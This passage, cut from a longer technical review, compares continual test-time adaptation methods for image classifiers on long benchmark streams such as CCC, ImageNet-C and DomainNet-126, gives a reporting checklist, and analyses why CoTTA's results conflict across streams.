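| ROID | 40.5 | 40.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| CMF | 40.6 | 39.9 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| PeTTA | 22.6 | 22.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Long memory improved CMF's score by 0.7 points on CCC-Medium but worsened it by 14 points on CCC-Hard. PeTTA scored almost the same with and without resets, so it was stable in these runs but gained very little from memory longer than 1,000 steps.

The 1,000-step interval does not suit every design. In the same paper, a version of ASR with a fixed reset schedule, which kept the partial resets and the pull towards earlier weights, averaged 7.7% accuracy across the three CCC levels when reset every 1,000 steps and 35.9% when reset every 20,000. Testers should therefore report RDumb in its original form, and try several intervals when they add resets to another method.

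### A reporting checklist

A long-run result is much easier to check and reproduce if the paper reports:

- the network and its pretrained weights, with the frozen model's accuracy on the exact stream
- the difficulty level, speed, seed and class order of the stream, and its length in both images and adaptation steps
- the batch size, optimizer and learning rate
- every setting that acts once per step, such as teacher smoothing, weight restoration and the reset interval, with intervals given in images as well as steps
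- the data and labels used for tuning, and any overlap with the test
- any source images or source statistics that the method needs
- the code version, and every departure from the published method
- accuracy at one higher and one lower learning rate
- results for the batch-statistics baseline, for RDumb in its original form, and for the method itself with periodic resets
- the score on each run, as well as the mean

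## What current methods achieve on long streams

The strongest methods of 2026 stay more accurate than the source model at all three CCC levels. With a ResNet-50, they still misclassify more than half of the images on CCC-Medium and nearly four in five on CCC-Hard. Several methods that do well on the two milder levels collapse on CCC-Hard. CoTTA can be the best method or one of the worst, depending on the stream.

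### CCC with a ResNet-50

In March 2026, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* compared 16 methods on all 27 CCC runs, some of them with add-ons. These are mean accuracies in percent:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| RDumb | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
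| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.86 | 40.89 | 13.71 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |
| CMF | 49.31 | 40.61 | 0.89 |
| CMF with ASR | 51.04 | 42.03 | 21.04 |
| PALM | 1.56 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

ROID blends its adapted weights with the source weights, and CMF also lets its copy of the source model drift. The periodic resets happen every 1,000 steps, as in RDumb. ReservoirTTA keeps several adapted versions of the model for different kinds of conditions, and PALM adjusts its learning rates during adaptation.

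ASR, the paper's own method, resets at least the last half of the layers when predictions become unusually concentrated. It resets the last 70% if the concentration score exceeds its moving average by 0.01, and all the layers if the excess is 0.025 or more. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions back towards their earlier values.

ROID with ASR scores 1.9 points higher than RDumb (2023) on CCC-Easy, 3.4 points higher on CCC-Medium and 12.4 points higher on CCC-Hard. The paper's headline figure, a 44.12% improvement on CCC-Hard, is the relative increase from 15.41% to 22.21%, or 6.8 points. Even the worst CCC-Hard run of ROID with ASR, at 20.40%, scored higher than the best run with periodic resets, at 17.98%.

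Most of the gain seems to come from not resetting the early layers and from choosing when to reset. On a single CCC-Hard run, the full ASR method scored 21.36%, compared with 15.99% when every reset covered the whole network and 17.16% when resets came at a fixed interval of 20,000 steps. Always resetting exactly half of the layers gave 20.80%, so varying the proportion adds little. ASR takes 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID, so a full CCC run takes about 6.5 hours instead of 4.1.

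It is less clear when adaptive timing helps. Mishra's resets, triggered by sudden changes in the predictions, beat RDumb by 5.7 points at the fastest CCC-Medium speed but by only 0.5 at the slowest. When ASR is applied to ETA, its lead over periodic resets is nearly the same at both speeds (2.3 and 2.8 points). Mishra's shortened streams contain only about six changes of corruption at the slowest speed, so the small gain there may be due more to the stream than to the method.

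CMF and ROID perform similarly except on CCC-Hard, where CMF fell below the source model in eight of nine runs. PALM, published in 2025, fell below the source model on all three CCC levels and also on CIN-C, where it averaged 12.7%, so CIN-C, the shorter test, would have been enough to reject it. But on the recurring stream of the four hardest corruptions, PALM averaged 30.7%, against 3.1% for the source model.

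In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher at the source weights. On a CCC-Medium run, this raised AdaContrast from 2.4% to 23.6%, CoTTA from 8.3% to 26.3%, RoTTA from 1.1% to 21.7% and PETAL from 13.1% to 16.3%. All four still scored below the batch-statistics baseline, which only recomputes the normalization statistics and reached 27.3% on the same run. AdaContrast's contrastive loss, used with a frozen teacher and none of the method's other components, reached 31.8%, still below RDumb's 37.0%.

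### CCC with a vision transformer

The transformer results include two more methods. REM compares predictions on an image with predictions on partly masked copies, and keeps the entropies of these predictions ranked by how much of the image is masked. Continual-MAE trains the network to reconstruct masked parts of images. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the nine CCC-Hard runs.

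| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | CCC-Hard, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 54.92 | 41.74 | 14.83 | 13.90–15.44 |
| REM | 66.16 | 57.99 | 10.97 | 3.80–38.45 |
| CMF | 61.52 | 51.50 | 1.79 | 0.13–5.34 |
| Continual-MAE | 51.15 | 43.48 | 26.92 | 22.70–30.27 |
| ROID | 60.85 | 52.19 | 14.30 | 1.00–25.75 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 60.60 | 51.68 | 25.72 | 23.76–28.01 |
| ROID with ASR | 61.48 | 53.55 | 28.09 | 27.31–28.85 |

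REM leads by more than four points on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, but its mean on CCC-Hard is below the source model's. Eight of its nine CCC-Hard runs scored between 3.8% and 10.7%, all below the source model, while the ninth scored 38.45%, higher than any other method in any CCC-Hard run, so the mean describes none of them well. The ninth run used the slowest speed and seed 44, but REM failed at that speed with the other two seeds and with that seed at the other two speeds.

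REM can apparently adapt very well to these images if it avoids collapse, and periodic resets might help it avoid collapse more often. The comparison doesn't include REM with resets, though testing it would be informative and would take little compute.

ROID's mean is misleading in a similar way, because ROID beat the source model in three runs and fell below it in six. Resets removed most of that variation. Continual-MAE has the opposite weakness to REM. It comes close to the best result on CCC-Hard but does worse than the source model on CCC-Easy, so testing on only one level could easily lead to picking the wrong method.

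On ViT-Tiny, a much smaller transformer, ROID scored 0.10% on CCC-Hard, no better than guessing. Neither periodic resets nor ASR changed the score. Slow accumulation of errors can't explain this, because resetting the model to its source weights every 1,000 steps leaves no time for it. The paper attributes the result to the network's limited capacity, but ETA with ASR reached 5.30% on the same network. A problem with ROID's settings or a numerical fault seems at least as likely a cause.

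Short tests are still common for new transformer methods. Baek and colleagues' main continual test is a single pass through 75,000 ImageNet-C images, 1% of the length of a CCC run. IMSE-Retrieval reaches 64.4% accuracy there, against 50.1% for the source model. This large gain may not carry over to CCC-Hard, since REM's large gains on the milder CCC levels did not predict its result there.

### Why long streams disagree about CoTTA

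CoTTA got the best score in Sójka and colleagues' test of 20 passes through ImageNet-C, but it collapses on CCC and fails on the first visit in Hoang and colleagues' recurring test. The table gives mean accuracies in percent with a ResNet-50 on six ImageNet-based streams. The image count for the 20 passes assumes the usual 5,000 images per corruption.

| Stream | Images | Class order | Source model | CoTTA |
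|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 1.5 million | Mixed | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| ImageNet-C, first recurring visit | 75,000 | Correlated | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| CIN-C | 750,000 | Mixed | 18.0 | 35.5 |
| CIN-C | 750,000 | Correlated | 18.0 | 35.3 |
| CCC-Easy | 7.5 million | Mixed | 33.9 | 17.5 |
| CCC-Medium, one run | 7.5 million | Mixed | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Correlated labels may not explain the failure on the first visit, since on CIN-C they worsen CoTTA's result by only 0.2 points. The CIN-C version should, if anything, be the harder of the two, because it has 50 images of each class per corruption instead of five, so a batch can contain far fewer classes.

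The learning rate is a more plausible explanation. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied it by 50, CoTTA's accuracy averaged 0.1% over 20 passes with mixed classes. Its accuracy on the first pass was therefore at most about 3%, which is similar to what Hoang and colleagues found. Hoang and colleagues say they kept settings as close as possible to the original ones, so a mismatch would have to be accidental. Running their code with mixed classes would show whether the class order matters. If CoTTA's error stayed near 98.6%, the cause would be the settings or the code.

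**Success on ImageNet-C and collapse on CCC.** Both streams mix the classes, and Sójka and colleagues used the same network and batch size for both, but several differences remain.

How often the conditions change has little effect on accuracy. CCC's slowest speed has a fifth as many transitions as its fastest, but CoTTA's accuracy was only 2.3 points higher at the slowest speed on CCC-Easy and 1.4 points on CCC-Medium.

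The types of corruption don't explain the collapse either. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* lists four corruptions for CCC-Easy, the same four as in the recurring stream on which CoTTA climbed to 37.2%. They are milder in CCC-Easy, yet CoTTA ended up far below the source model there. But the recurring stream has 400,000 images and CCC-Easy has 7.5 million, so CoTTA could have been doing well on CCC-Easy after 400,000 images.

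Stream length could therefore explain much of the conflict. CoTTA's 8.3% accuracy over the 7.5 million images of CCC-Medium amounts to 622,500 correct predictions. The source model would need 3.7 million images to get that many right, so CoTTA may have stayed ahead of it well beyond 1.5 million images, the length of the 20 ImageNet-C passes.

Length probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Even if CoTTA had got every CCC image after the first 1.5 million wrong, its accuracy up to that point could have been at most

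622,500 / 1,500,000 = 41.5%.

That is 11 points below its average over the same number of images on repeated ImageNet-C. RDumb's accuracy differs by less than five points between the two streams, so difficulty explains only part of the gap.

Repeated photographs may account for some of the rest. The 20 passes show the same 5,000 photographs 300 times each, whereas CCC uses 50,000 and keeps changing the crop and the mixture of corruptions. Nobody has measured how much of CoTTA's 16-point gain between one pass and 20 would carry over to unfamiliar photographs. This could be measured by testing a temporary copy of the model on held-out images after each pass.

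The moving teacher contributes to the collapse. Freezing it raised CoTTA's accuracy by 18.0 points on CCC but lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on repeated ImageNet-C. CoTTA's success on ImageNet-C also depends on how slowly the teacher moves. Lowering the teacher's smoothing factor β from 0.999 to 0.99 reduced mean accuracy from 52.8% to 23.6%, and at 0.9 it was 0.3%.

Reducing the batch size from 64 to 10 lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 3.8% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 8.3% to 17.3% on CCC, slightly above the source model's. Smaller batches mean more updates over the same stream, so the CCC result is inconsistent with the idea that more updates always do more damage.

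The most useful missing experiment is to run CoTTA with its default settings for 100 passes over ImageNet-C, since the published 100-repetition run used a slower teacher. The stream would contain 7.5 million images, exactly as many as a CCC run. If CoTTA collapsed during this run, stream length would be enough to explain the conflict. If it stayed near 50%, the content of CCC would have to be the cause.

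### Drawings, paintings and sketches

These corruptions are all synthetic, so the methods might behave differently on other kinds of change. Sójka and colleagues tested this on two image datasets with other styles: DomainNet-126, a version of DomainNet with 126 classes, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes.

Twenty passes of ImageNet-R make 600,000 images, 8% of a CCC run. Twenty passes of DomainNet-126 make about 1.45 million, or 19%, if the image lists match those of Hoang and colleagues. These are mean accuracies in percent with batches of 64:

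| Method | ImageNet-R, 1 pass | 20 passes | DomainNet-126, 1 pass | 20 passes | CCC-Medium, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 36.2 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| Tent | 42.6 | 36.4 | 58.0 | 18.4 | 1.2 |
| EATA | 45.8 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 36.3 |
| SAR | 42.8 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 22.3 |
| RDumb | 46.2 | 47.5 | 58.9 | 59.0 | 37.0 |
| AdaContrast | 40.9 | 26.5 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 2.4 |
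| CoTTA | 42.8 | 50.5 | 58.9 | 45.6 | 8.3 |
| RoTTA | 39.2 | 43.4 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
| PETAL | 40.0 | 40.7 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 13.1 |

Every method beat the source model after one pass through either DomainNet-126 or ImageNet-R. After 20 passes, Tent, CoTTA and RoTTA had fallen below the source model on DomainNet-126, as had AdaContrast on ImageNet-R. Late failure is therefore not limited to synthetic corruptions.

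CCC was a conservative predictor of these results. Every method that collapsed on either collection also collapsed on CCC, and the three that passed CCC passed both collections. But PETAL and AdaContrast also failed CCC, even though PETAL passed both collections and AdaContrast kept almost all of its accuracy on DomainNet-126.

With batches of ten, CoTTA scored just above the source model on CCC but averaged 6.0% over 20 passes of DomainNet-126, a collapse that CCC did not reveal. Its one-pass score on DomainNet-126, 52.0%, was already below the source model's. The batch-statistics baseline also started below the source model, at 46.5%, which suggests that poor normalization statistics caused the low initial scores. The one-pass figures need some caution, because the same baseline scored 49.6% over 20 passes. It carries nothing from one batch to the next, so its two scores should be nearly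 equal.

At each step, CoTTA restores a random fraction of its weights to their source values. On DomainNet-126, raising that fraction from 0.1% to 1% lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 13.7%, while a fraction of 0.001% gave 55.0%, just above the source model. This is surprising because restoring more weights should protect the model. Perhaps a random mixture of source and adapted weights works worse than either set alone.

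### Methods still falling on the last visit

Performance declines slowly from visit to visit on the 109-class stream in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. The source model scores 32.5% on this stream. The last column gives the average fall in points per visit between visits 10 and 20.

| Method | Visit 1 | Best visit | Visit 20 | Fall per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
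| SAR | 40.9 | 43.3 | 33.1 | 0.7 |
| RoTTA | 39.9 | 44.4 | 34.3 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 41.2 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 0.3 |
| CoTTA | 41.8 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 0.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 46.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| RMT | 43.2 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 0.0 |

None of the six methods collapsed during the run, but that result depends heavily on the run stopping at visit 20. By then SAR was only 0.6 points above the source model and losing about 0.7 a visit. If the others kept declining at the same rates, RoTTA would cross the threshold in two or three more visits, ETA in about six and CoTTA in about 20.

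The ranking also differs from the one on CCC-Hard. ASR improves ROID's mean by only 0.3 points on this stream, and RMT finishes slightly ahead of both. RMT uses source images during adaptation, which gives it an advantage, and its source-free version finishes at 43.7%.

A few methods failed on the first visit. ViDA scored 0.01% and PETAL 0.03%, far below the 0.9% expected from guessing among 109 classes. Scores that low suggest a fault in the set-up, or predictions outside the 109 classes, more than accumulated errors.

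### Driving scenes

Pictures in new styles are a real change of content, but they don't change over time as a camera's surroundings do. The closest long test from Sójka and colleagues is a repeated, simulated day-to-night drive from the CarlaTTA dataset, on which the model adapts to one image at a time. They give its length in passes, not images, so it can't be compared directly with CCC.

CoTTA deteriorated gradually at four of the five learning rates, including its default. At the default, replacing its moving teacher with a frozen one raised mean intersection over union from 50.9% to 60.8%, above the source model's 58.4%. At ten times that learning rate, the same change raised the score from 33.9% to 54.3%, still below the source model.

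CoTTA's score, by contrast, did not fall in the CoTTA paper's ten-visit test on real street scenes, but that stream is only about 0.2% as long as a CCC run. That test also used Segformer, a transformer, while the CarlaTTA test used DeepLab-V2, an older convolutional network. Running both networks on both streams for the same number of images would show whether CoTTA's stability came from the real scenes, the transformer or the shorter test.
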